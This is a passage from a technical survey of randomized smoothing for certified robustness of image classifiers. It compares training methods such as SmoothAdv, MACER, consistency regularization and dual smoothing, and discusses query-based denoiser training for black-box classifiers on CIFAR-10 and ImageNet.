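With one draw, the expected value of the estimate is exactly the average loss, the objective that SmoothAdv was meant to avoid. Eight draws, the most that Salman and colleagues used in training, remove most of the difference between the estimate's expected value and SmoothAdv's intended objective.

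The bias matters less than it appears from the table. For any set of draws, F̄ is a positive number, so −ḡ/F̄ points in the same direction as −ḡ. The vector −ḡ is an unbiased backpropagated estimate of the negative gradient of E[F_y], and lowering E[F_y] is equivalent to raising −log E[F_y]. If the attack moves a fixed distance at each step, F̄ cancels, so an attacker who dropped the logarithm and used ḡ with the same noise would take the same steps and arrive at the same x̂.

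Salman and colleagues give PGD a constant step size of 2ε/T. This is a distance, which suggests that they normalize the gradient, and that would cancel F̄. The attack library torchattacks contains a version adapted from their code for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. This version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so F̄ cancels there too. Without normalization, F̄ would change the length of the steps but not their direction.

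Normalizing introduces its own bias, because the average of many unit vectors may not point in the same direction as the average gradient. But this bias affects the plug-in gradient and ḡ equally, and it shrinks as m grows.

### Why the value-based attack was weak

Alternatively, the attacker can minimize E[F_y(x′ + δ)] with the value-based estimator, which Salman and colleagues used without a baseline. The estimator is unbiased, needs no backward pass and can be used to attack the hard vote directly. But in their experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack was quite weak. They speculated that the estimator's variance was too high but did not test this.

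The logarithm's bias cannot explain the difference, because it does not change the direction of the plug-in gradient. A calculation for a favourable case shows that the variance can. In this case, a CIFAR-10 image has a hard vote of 0.9 for the true class at σ = 0.25, and the base classifier is the half-space that gives the steepest possible slope, 0.70. The attacker has ε = 0.5, 20 steps of length 2ε/T = 0.05, and 128 fresh noise draws per step. Flipping the vote requires a move of 0.32 along the gradient.

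| Gradient used | Share of the first step along the true gradient | Vote after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0.24 |
| Values, no baseline | 4% | 0.87 |
| Values minus their average | 12% | 0.77 |

With the exact gradient, the attack flips the vote on its seventh step. Without a baseline, the value-based attack uses up its 20 steps, mostly on sideways moves that don't affect the vote. High variance alone can therefore explain a weak attack.

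Reusing the noise steadies SmoothAdv but would make its value-based version even weaker. Every step of the value-based attack is a weighted sum of the noise vectors, so with 128 reused vectors the whole perturbation lies in a 128-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. The gradient's projection onto a random subspace of that size has only about √(128/3,072) ≈ 20% of the gradient's length. In the example, the vote could not fall below about 0.81, regardless of the number of steps or the baseline subtracted. Backpropagated gradients do not have this limit because they need not lie in the span of the noise.

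For a real network, the smoothed probability may be much flatter than in this example, which would make the value-based estimate even worse relative to the gradient. Measuring the angle between the two estimates at the same images would test the conjecture more directly.

### Training with a single noise draw

Salman and colleagues kept m small to limit computation, and many of their models used m = 1. The average then contains one probability, so the attack maximizes −log F_y(x′ + δ₁) with δ₁ fixed. This is an ordinary attack on the base classifier that starts from the noisy image x + δ₁ instead of the clean image x.

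SmoothAdv with one draw (m = 1) is a weak attack on a smoothed classifier that has already been trained. On Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, it did less damage than plain PGD on the base classifier. The attack grew stronger with more draws, up to 128, but further draws brought no noticeable improvement. The weakness at m = 1 is unsurprising because the attacker fits the perturbation to one noise vector, while the smoothed classifier votes over many others.

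In training, the same attack works well, and an inequality helps to explain why. An attacker who sees the noise before choosing x′ is at least as strong as one who must choose x′ first:

E[min F_y(x′ + δ)] ≤ min E[F_y(x′ + δ)],

where each minimum runs over the points x′ within ε of x. If a network keeps the true class's probability high against the attacker who sees the noise, its smoothed version keeps it high against the real one. Training with m = 1 therefore prepares the network for a stronger opponent than it will face. Larger values of m bring the opponent closer to the real one, and models trained with more draws did tend to have higher certified accuracy.

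The order of the attack and the noise also matters. With one noise draw and two attack steps, Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with a method that attacks the clean image and then adds noise. Both methods train on images that contain an attack and Gaussian noise, but SmoothAdv's models were more robust overall. A perturbation computed at the clean image exploits the base classifier's behaviour there, and noisy images are almost never close to the clean image.

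### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Salman and colleagues kept Cohen and colleagues' networks (ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet) and their certification procedure, so any gain had to come from training. On CIFAR-10 they used 1, 2, 4 or 8 noise draws and 2 to 10 attack steps. The best certified accuracies in 2019 were:

| CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
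| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 37% to 43% at radius 1.0. Later methods have changed the state of the art (see the section on training on the certified radius).

Each figure is the best result over many trained models. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv was tried with up to 640 combinations of settings, while training on noise alone was tried with four noise levels. Selecting the best of many results biases the figure upward, but with 10,000 test images the standard error is only about half a percentage point, so this bias cannot explain a gain of 15 points. The ImageNet comparison is less certain because it uses 500 test images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

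SmoothAdv's models had higher certified accuracies than Cohen and colleagues' models had under attack. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so SmoothAdv's models were more robust, not just easier to certify.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the new objective. On CIFAR-10, training with a single draw reached 54% at radius 0.5, which accounts for 11 of the 15 points gained. All the ImageNet models also used a single draw, but with m = 1 the estimates of SmoothAdv's loss and the average loss are identical, so the ImageNet results cannot show that one objective is better than the other. Much of the improvement seems to come from attacking noisy images at all. The evidence for SmoothAdv's objective is that attacks on the average loss failed and that larger m brought further gains. A training run against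 the average loss with eight draws would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report one.

The attack radius ε sets a trade-off of its own. These figures are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with two steps of DDN and one noise draw:

| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 77% | 65% | 51% | 39% |
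| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 64% | 59% | 53% | 45% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 53% | 49% | 46% | 42% |

The figures for noise alone differ slightly from those that Cohen and colleagues reported. A small ε improved accuracy at every radius in the table. Raising ε to 1.0 improved accuracy a little more at the larger radii but lowered standard accuracy by 13 points. An ε of 2.0 was worse than 1.0 everywhere.

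Pre-training on a reduced version of ImageNet raised the 58% to 62%, and adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels raised it to 63%.

### Training cost and cheaper successors

With m noise draws and T attack steps, each weight update requires m(T + 1) forward and backward passes per image, because each draw takes T passes to find x̂ and one more to train on it. Training on noise alone requires one pass. Adversarial training therefore takes 3 times as many passes with one draw and two steps, and 88 times as many with eight draws and ten steps. On CIFAR-10, training took Salman and colleagues between a few hours and a few days on one GPU. On ImageNet, training on four GPUs took from two days with noise alone to six days with SmoothAdv, even though they limited the attack to one draw and at most two steps.

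Searching for good settings multiplies this computation. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) criticize SmoothAdv for requiring heavy tuning at each noise level, and MACER, which trains on the certified radius without an attack, for needing three times as many epochs. Their method, AdvMacer, finds x̂ with SmoothAdv's attack, then trains on the loss of the averaged probabilities at x̂ plus a penalty if the estimated certified radius there is too small. Unlike SmoothAdv, it uses the loss of the averaged probabilities for both the attack and training.

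Liu and colleagues report that AdvMacer takes the same amount of computation as SmoothAdv, trains about three times faster than MACER and achieves larger certified radii than either. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, its average certified radius was up to 124% larger than MACER's after the same training time. AdvMacer has two more settings than SmoothAdv, the weight of the radius penalty and its threshold, so it is not obviously easier to tune.

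They also propose averaging the outputs of several networks before smoothing, which requires no further training if the networks already exist. This increased the certified radius by up to 8% over SmoothAdv. But certification takes more computation, because every network in the ensemble has to process every noisy copy.

Other work kept SmoothAdv and changed other parts of training. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives more weight in training to images whose misclassification would be especially costly. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) combines certified robustness with differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one training example. It describes SmoothAdv as one of the most effective training methods and keeps its plug-in gradient.

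### The value-based gradient after SmoothAdv

Salman and colleagues called further study of the value-based attack an interesting direction. Two obvious improvements to its gradient estimator, antithetic pairs and differences from a central value, already existed. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) had compared both with the plain estimator for reinforcement learning policies, and gave examples in which each improvement beats the other.

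Later work on smoothed classifiers mostly did not use the value form, even where it seemed a natural fit. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) certifies classifiers against attacks that move brightness between pixels. Testing its defence required attacking a hard smoothed classifier, which has no useful gradient to backpropagate, so it followed SmoothAdv and attacked a soft version that averages the network's probabilities. Delattre and colleagues did use the antithetic form of Stein's lemma in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, but to halve the slope bound in a proof rather than to attack a classifier.

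The half-space example suggests that a retry with variance reduction, using fresh noise and subtracting the average value, would flip the vote in about 45 steps of length 0.05 and keep the perturbation within the allowed distance of 0.5. This would take about 5,800 evaluations, whereas the exact gradient needs seven steps. Such an attack may be practical for testing a finished hard classifier, but it makes little sense during training, when the defender already has the network's gradients and would save only the backward passes.

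Value-based gradients remain important to attackers who can only query a classifier, and some defences try to raise the variance of these gradients further. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses a defence that answers each query at random from one of two functions whose outputs differ by at most η. An attacker who compares outputs at two points a small distance μ apart may get answers from different functions, which adds an error of up to η/μ times the random search direction. This error is large for the tiny steps that approximate an ordinary derivative, but at the scale of smoothing noise, with μ = 0.25, the factor 1/μ is only 4.

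## Training on the certified radius

SmoothAdv enlarges certified radii indirectly, by training on points that an attack finds. The radius is an explicit function of the class probabilities under noise, so a defender can also train the weights to increase it directly, without an attack. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), short for "maximizing the certified radius", introduced a training method that does this.

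### Why vote counts give no weight gradient

To increase the radius, training needs the gradient of the hard vote p_y(x) with respect to the weights θ. Suppose the base classifier returns the true class on 13 of 16 noisy copies. The fraction 13/16 is an unbiased estimate of p_y(x), but a tiny change in the weights leaves all 16 predictions the same unless a copy lies exactly on the decision boundary. The fraction therefore has zero gradient, however many copies are sampled.

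The hard vote changes with the weights, because changing the weights moves the decision boundary through the noise distribution. Differentiating the sampled fraction misses this effect, and Stein's lemma cannot in general recover it, because the noise is added to the pixels rather than the weights.

### The soft radius

MACER replaces each hard vote with the averaged probability G_k(x) = E[F_k(x + δ)]. The slope bound from the section on certificates holds for any function between 0 and 1, so

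R_soft = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(G_y) − Φ⁻¹(G_B))

is a valid certified radius for the soft smoothed classifier, where B is now the strongest wrong class. The sampled average of F_k changes smoothly with the weights, and backpropagation through the network at the noisy inputs gives an unbiased estimate of ∇_θ G_k. Stein's lemma thus justifies the radius but plays no part in the weight gradient.

The replacement can introduce a large error, because certification still uses the hard vote. The two invented networks from the first section show this at σ = 0.5. As in SmoothAdv, β multiplies the logits:

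| | Hard radius | Soft radius, β = 1 | Soft radius, β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Network 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

With β = 1, the soft radius ranks the wrong network higher. With β = 16, the value Zhai and colleagues use, this error almost disappears, but so does most of the gradient. For a noisy copy with a probability of 0.6 at β = 1, raising β to 16 reduces the derivative of the probability with respect to the margin from 0.24 to 0.024. For a copy at 0.99, the derivative falls from 0.01 to practically zero. Only copies very close to the boundary still affect the weights. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless found that a larger β gave better results, and that applying it only to the radius term kept training stable.

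### Capping the radius

The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 5.7 at p = 0.9, 38 at 0.99 and 297 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Without a cap, a few images that are already safe could dominate each weight update. MACER therefore stops rewarding a larger radius for an image once the difference Φ⁻¹(G_y) − Φ⁻¹(G_B) reaches γ = 8. This is a radius of 4σ, just above the 3.8σ that 100,000 noisy copies can certify. The cap is loose, since with two classes it still allows a slope of about 7,500.

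With Ĝ for the averages over the sampled noise, the loss for one image is

−log Ĝ_y + (λσ/2) max(γ − (Φ⁻¹(Ĝ_y) − Φ⁻¹(Ĝ_B)), 0),

where λ sets the weight of the radius term. The first term is the loss of the averaged probabilities. The second applies only if the soft smoothed classifier is correct on the image. This restriction matters. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, tried rewarding the radius of whichever class the smoothed classifier predicted, and training was unstable. They point out that a classifier can lower such a loss by being confidently wrong.

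Like SmoothAdv's logarithm, Φ⁻¹(Ĝ) is a biased estimate, but the bias matters more here because the length of each image's gradient determines how much that image counts in the batch. Errors in Ĝ can therefore shift training towards the wrong images. Zhai and colleagues used 16 noise draws per image on CIFAR-10, which worked clearly better than one. They used only two on ImageNet.

### MACER's results and training time

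Zhai and colleagues compared models by their average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. By this measure MACER beat SmoothAdv at every noise level on CIFAR-10. However, Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, found that the code had evaluated only 500 consecutive test images. They repeated the evaluation on all 10,000:

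| | SmoothAdv, as in *MACER* | MACER, as in *MACER* | SmoothAdv, all images | MACER, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.691 |
| σ = 1.00 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.744 |

On the full test set, the best SmoothAdv models outperform MACER at every noise level. At σ = 0.25, however, MACER has higher standard accuracy (80% against 73%) and almost the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (56% against 57%).

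MACER's main advantage is therefore its speed. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues measured 62 hours of training on CIFAR-10, compared with 83 for SmoothAdv and 1.3 for training with noise alone. On ImageNet, MACER took 118 hours, SmoothAdv 193 and noise alone 54. The CIFAR-10 models trained for 440 epochs with MACER and 150 with SmoothAdv. When Zhai and colleagues also limited MACER to 150 epochs, it took a quarter of SmoothAdv's time and performed comparably.

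### Reducing variation under noise

A base classifier that gives the same answer on every noisy copy of an input has the largest radius that sampling can certify. Two other methods encourage this consistency without including the radius in the loss.

Feng and colleagues add a penalty on the strongest wrong class B to the average loss:

E[−log F_y(x + δ)] + λ log G_B(x).

Lowering G_B widens the gap between the two leading classes if the image is correctly classified, and helps correct the prediction if it is not. Feng and colleagues considered estimating the smoothed probabilities by vote fractions, which are unbiased, but rejected them because a few votes give too coarse an estimate. Instead, they average the soft probabilities over eight draws on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

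At σ = 0.25 with a small λ, the penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 57% on ImageNet. Standard accuracy rose by 3 points on both. With a single draw, the penalty cannot measure variation between noisy copies, so the ImageNet gain must come from suppressing the wrong class on each copy separately. Feng and colleagues report no training hours, but they say the ImageNet version adds little computation compared with training on noise alone. SmoothAdv needed an attack to reach 56% on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues' curves show a further gain over SmoothAdv when the penalty is combined with adversarial training.

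Jeong and Shin penalize disagreement directly. Let F̂ be the average of the probability vectors over the noise draws. Their loss is

E[−log F_y(x + δ)] + λ E[−Σₖ F̂ₖ log Fₖ(x + δ)].

The second term equals the average divergence of the individual predictions from F̂ plus the entropy of F̂, which measures how evenly F̂ spreads its probability over the classes. The entropy is needed because the individual predictions also agree when the network gives every class the same probability. When Jeong and Shin penalized only disagreement, a large λ often pushed predictions towards this useless solution. Measuring disagreement takes at least two noise draws, and two worked nearly as well as eight.

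They trained these models on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, all on the same type of GPU:

| | Training hours | GPU memory | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 4.6 | 2.9 GB | 0.525 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 8.7 | 2.9 GB | 0.737 |
| MACER | 14.1 | 9.4 GB | 0.691 |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 23.1 | 3.0 GB | 0.717 |

Only comparisons within one paper are safe here. MACER takes 3 times as long as noise training in this table but 47 times as long in Zhai and colleagues' measurements. The larger ratio is what we would expect from 16 draws and 440 epochs.

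In this setting, consistency training lowered standard accuracy from 66% to 59% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22% to 38%. On ImageNet at the same noise level, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 48% with consistency training, 46% with noise alone and 49% with SmoothAdv.

Jeong and Shin also object to MACER's soft radius. A network can have a large certified radius without high confidence, as Network 1 does, and maximizing averaged probabilities steers training away from such networks. A large β weakens this objection, as the table of soft radii shows, but Jeong and Shin still observed much larger and more variable logit gaps in MACER's networks than in their own.

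Averaging several networks also reduces variation. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021), averaging k networks multiplies the variance of the margin under noise by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, where ζ is the correlation between the networks' responses to the noise. This factor approaches ζ as k grows, so the benefit levels off. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over their best member, to 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet.

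### The dispute over average certified radius

When Jeong and Shin raised λ to 40 on handwritten digits, the network often certified the largest possible radius for every image while its accuracy fell to chance. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) base their first argument in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* on such a classifier. If it always returns the same class, it is correct on every image of that class with p_A = 1, so its average certified radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

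They compare the constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. The ranking depends on the number of noisy copies. With 50, the constant classifier has the larger average radius, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100, its radius is smaller, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it is larger again. This example is less worrying for ten classes, where the constant classifier's average radius with 100,000 copies is 0.38 at σ = 1, compared with 0.53 for ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10.

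The second argument applies to realistic models. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. The measure therefore increases sharply with small improvements on easy images but does not change with most improvements on hard ones.

To test whether this explains published progress, Sun and colleagues trained a network to do well on easy images only. They discarded training images with a low p_A partway through training, sampled the easiest remaining ones more often, and searched for noise vectors of the usual length that the classifier got wrong. These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, including CAT-RS, a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images:

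| | Average certified radius | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, 4 draws | 0.562 | 69% | 46% | 24% | 9% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 65% | 50% | 34% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65% | 50% | 34% | 20% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64% | 50% | 36% | 23% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62% | 51% | 39% | 27% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59% | 50% | 39% | 29% |

From the first row of the table to the last, the average radius rises by a third while standard accuracy falls by 9 points. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 barely changes after the first row, so a ranking by average radius mostly reflects performance at large radii.

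At this noise level, most of the loss in standard accuracy seems to come from the adversarial noise, not from neglecting hard images. When Sun and colleagues discarded and reweighted images but left out the search for bad noise vectors, standard accuracy stayed at 69%, and certified accuracy was higher than for noise training at every larger radius. The search alone lowered standard accuracy to 63%.

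The main defence of the average certified radius comes from Zhai and colleagues, who used it because curves of certified accuracy against radius often cross, and the average, which is the area under the curve, gives a single number for comparison. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, since certified accuracy at large radii did improve, but they object to using the average as the main evidence. Of ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that customized a model and claimed the best results, seven relied on the average alone. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, or the full distribution of p_A across images.

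### Choosing the noise level for each image

Reporting the best σ for each radius still means using the same σ for all images at that radius. More noise could give an image far from the decision boundary a larger radius, while an image near the boundary needs less noise to be classified correctly. But if σ depends on the input, an attacker who perturbs the image can also change σ, which the standard certificate assumes is constant.

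The effect can be large in high dimensions. By the formula behind the heat equation, a class probability can change with σ at a rate of up to about √(d/π)/σ, compared with at most 0.40/σ for a change in x. Their ratio is √(2d), or 78 for CIFAR-10. For example, noise vectors for a CIFAR-10 image have lengths close to 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45. If a base classifier returned one class for noisy copies more than 26.3 from the image and another class for closer ones, its vote would switch almost completely between the two noise levels, even if the image hardly changed.

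Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) prove in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that when σ depends on the input, the worst-case decision region is a ball or its exterior instead of a half-space. If p_A = 0.999 on a CIFAR-10 image, no certificate can cover a nearby point whose σ is less than 0.953 times the image's own. For ImageNet the limit is 0.994. The two values of σ must be even closer to certify a point farther away. Earlier methods with variable noise did not account for this, so their certificates were not justified. Súkeník and colleagues give a valid procedure for a σ that changes very slowly, but it leaves little freedom to adapt the noise.

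*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) allows large differences in σ by requiring it to be constant near each image. A first smoothed classifier chooses one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and has a certified radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen level to classify the image, with the usual certified radius R_c. Within the smaller of the two radii, all points use the same noise level, so the ordinary theorem applies. Each certificate gets half of the permitted error probability. Keeping σ constant avoids Súkeník and colleagues' restriction because, with equal noise levels, the worst case is again a half-space and the original proof also works. The paper instead credits its own proof, which uses the slope bound.

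The first classifier learns from labels. For each training image, the method uses 100 noisy copies to estimate the certified radius at every candidate noise level, and favours the level with the largest radius. The method needs no derivative with respect to σ.

These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet. The fixed levels use a diffusion denoiser and a pre-trained classifier, and Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image:

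| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the middle radii, but at each of those radii one of the fixed noise levels does better than dual smoothing. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certified 45% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39% for Multiscale and 57% for a fixed σ of 0.25. It beat all the fixed levels from radius 1.75 upwards, where it certified less than 9% of images. Its advantage is that one system covers both small and large radii, but a defender who cares about one particular radius is usually better off with a fixed σ. Certification took 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 60% longer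 than with a fixed level.

### Certified accuracies in 2025

Sun and colleagues' study of the metric, which appeared at a conference in 2025, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* together compare most of the methods in this section. The highest certified accuracies in their main comparisons are:

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | σ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.25 | Easy images only |
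| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 39% | 0.5 | Easy images only |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 29% | 0.5 | Easy images only |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 21% | 1.0 | Easy images only |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64% | 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 38% | 0.5 | SmoothMix |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 27% | 1.0 | Easy images only |

SmoothMix is a 2021 training method that calibrates the smoothed classifier's confidence. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, SmoothAdv and CAT-RS are within 0.2 points of the best figure, which is too small a difference to rank them. The diffusion results used 10,000 noisy copies per image, while the others used 100,000. The smaller sample puts the denoiser at a disadvantage near the largest radius each σ allows.

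On CIFAR-10, six years of new training objectives added only about one point to SmoothAdv's best results at radii 0.5 and 1.0, and SmoothAdv with extra training data is still ahead at radius 0.5. ImageNet results improved by 8 to 9 points at the same radii, but those gains came with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a large pre-trained classifier, not with a better way to train on the radius.

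## Defending a classifier that can only be queried

The best ImageNet results in the previous section came from putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. This arrangement also suits customers of a commercial image-recognition service, who can submit images and receive class probabilities but cannot access the network's weights or gradients. They can train their own denoiser, but the loss depends on the classifier, and they cannot backpropagate through a network they can only query.

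### Surrogate models

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman and colleagues treat the denoiser D_θ and the fixed classifier together as the base classifier. The Gaussian noise is added before the denoiser, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers the pair. The certificate therefore holds even if the denoiser is poor, though the certified radius will be small.

They trained denoisers with two losses. The first is the mean squared error ‖D_θ(x + δ) − x‖², which does not involve the classifier. The second, the stability loss, is

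E[−log F_c(D_θ(x + δ))],

where c is the class that the classifier returns for the clean image x. It needs no human labels. Denoisers trained with the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy, even though their images looked worse and contained strange artefacts. For certification, a denoised image only has to fall in the right class.

The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier. When these were unavailable, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on surrogates, other classifiers for the same task whose gradients they could compute, and hoped it would also work with the target classifier. This worked well on ImageNet, where the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 was 31% with a smaller ResNet as the surrogate and 33% with backpropagation through the ResNet-50 itself. On CIFAR-10, surrogates gave only 20%, compared with 41% for backpropagation, although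 Salman and colleagues used up to 14 surrogates.

Salman and colleagues also tested four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, on 100 ImageNet pictures. Denoisers trained on surrogates, without access to the services' models, generally gave the best certificates. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies per picture at σ = 0.25. At Cohen and colleagues' confidence level, that number of copies limits the certified radius to about 0.37, however good the denoiser is.

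Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, object that choosing a surrogate requires knowing what kind of model the service uses and what it does. This may be hard, for example, for someone without medical expertise who is defending a medical system. Their method queries the classifier itself instead of using surrogates.

### From queries to weight gradients

Let z = D_θ(x + δ) be the denoised image and g(z) its stability loss, which the defender can compute from the probabilities the classifier returns. As in the section on estimators, the weight gradient is Jᵀ∇_z g, where J contains the derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to its weights and comes from backpropagation. The defender needs queries only to estimate ∇_z g, which has one entry per pixel value, regardless of how many weights the denoiser has.

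For each noisy training image, the method works as follows:

1. It computes z and queries the classifier there.
2. It queries the classifier at q nearby points z + μuᵢ, where the uᵢ are directions of length 1 and μ is a small step.
3. It combines the differences g(z + μuᵢ) − g(z) into an estimate a of ∇_z g.
4. It holds a fixed and backpropagates the single number a·D_θ(x + δ) through the denoiser.

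The gradient in step 4 is Jᵀa, so the method doesn't need to store the large matrix J. Because Jᵀa is linear in a, any unbiased estimate of ∇_z g gives an unbiased weight gradient.

Zhang and colleagues compare two choices of direction. The random-direction estimate draws the uᵢ uniformly from the unit sphere:

a = (1/q) Σᵢ (d/μ)(g(z + μuᵢ) − g(z)) uᵢ.

The coordinate-by-coordinate estimate changes one entry of z at a time and divides each difference by μ. It needs one query per entry, plus the shared query at z.

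The random-direction estimate is close to the value-based estimator with baseline g(z), but all its directions have the same length. Its expected value is the gradient of g averaged over a ball of radius μ. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the gradient of a Gaussian average. That is not exactly right, but it makes little difference here because in 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation μ/√d almost always has a length close to μ.

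### Probing noise and smoothing noise

The calculation now includes two kinds of noise. The smoothing noise δ comes before the denoiser, and its standard deviation σ sets the scale of the certified radius. The probing steps μuᵢ come after the denoiser and are used only to estimate a gradient during training. Certification does not use them, so the defender can choose μ freely.

Zhang and colleagues set the length of a probing step, μ, to 0.005. They give the variance of the smoothing noise as 0.25, which would mean σ = 0.5, but their results for noise training match Cohen and colleagues' figures for σ = 0.25. With σ = 0.25, a typical smoothing vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 13.9, nearly 2,800 times the length of a probing step.

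With so small a step, the estimator's target is almost the ordinary gradient of g at z, so the extra noise that Stein's lemma requires at the denoiser's output hardly changes the training objective. But a small step works only if the classifier returns precise probabilities. If it returned only the top class, almost every probe would get the same class as z, and the estimated gradient would be zero. The probes would need wider noise to reach the decision boundary.

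Sending queries as ordinary image files would also be a problem. A random probe of length 0.005 changes each pixel value by about 0.00009, or a fortieth of a brightness level, and a file with 256 levels would round this away. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by running the "black-box" classifiers themselves. A customer of a real service might need much larger probes.

### Lowering the dimension with an autoencoder

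The method performs badly when applied directly to the denoised image. With 192 random directions, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 was 5%, compared with 30% for the same denoiser trained by backpropagation. The variance of the estimate grows with the dimension d, and q = 192 directions are few for d = 3,072 pixel values. If the loss is locally linear, the typical error is √((d − 1)/q) ≈ 4 times the length of the gradient. Estimating one coordinate at a time would remove this error but take 3,072 queries per image at every training step.

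Zhang and colleagues therefore put an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that vector. For CIFAR-10, the vector has 192 entries, a sixteenth as many as the image.

The defender first trains the autoencoder to reconstruct clean images, then freezes the decoder and treats it as part of the black box, which then takes 192 numbers as input instead of 3,072. The defender uses queries to estimate the gradient with respect to these numbers and backpropagates it through the encoder and the denoiser. For the same number of random directions, the relative error falls by a factor of four, and the coordinate-by-coordinate estimate needs only 192 queries.

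The following table sets the calculated error for a locally linear loss beside Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results:

| Gradient estimate | Queries | Error relative to gradient | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, random | 20 | 12.4 | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Pixels, random | 100 | 5.5 | 41.4% | 4.8% |
| Pixels, random | 192 | 4.0 | 44.8% | 5.1% |
| Autoencoder, random | 20 | 3.1 | 42.7% | 17.9% |
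| Autoencoder, random | 100 | 1.4 | 58.6% | 24.3% |
| Autoencoder, random | 192 | 1.0 | 63.1% | 27.8% |
| Autoencoder, by coordinate | 192 | 0 | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Pixels, backpropagation | – | 0 | 71.8% | 30.2% |
| Autoencoder, backpropagation | – | 0 | 76.0% | 38.5% |

Among the query-based rows, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises steadily as the calculated error falls. The defence certifies more images using 20 queries with the autoencoder than using 192 queries without it. At 192 queries, switching from random directions to coordinates raises certified accuracy by almost 8 points.

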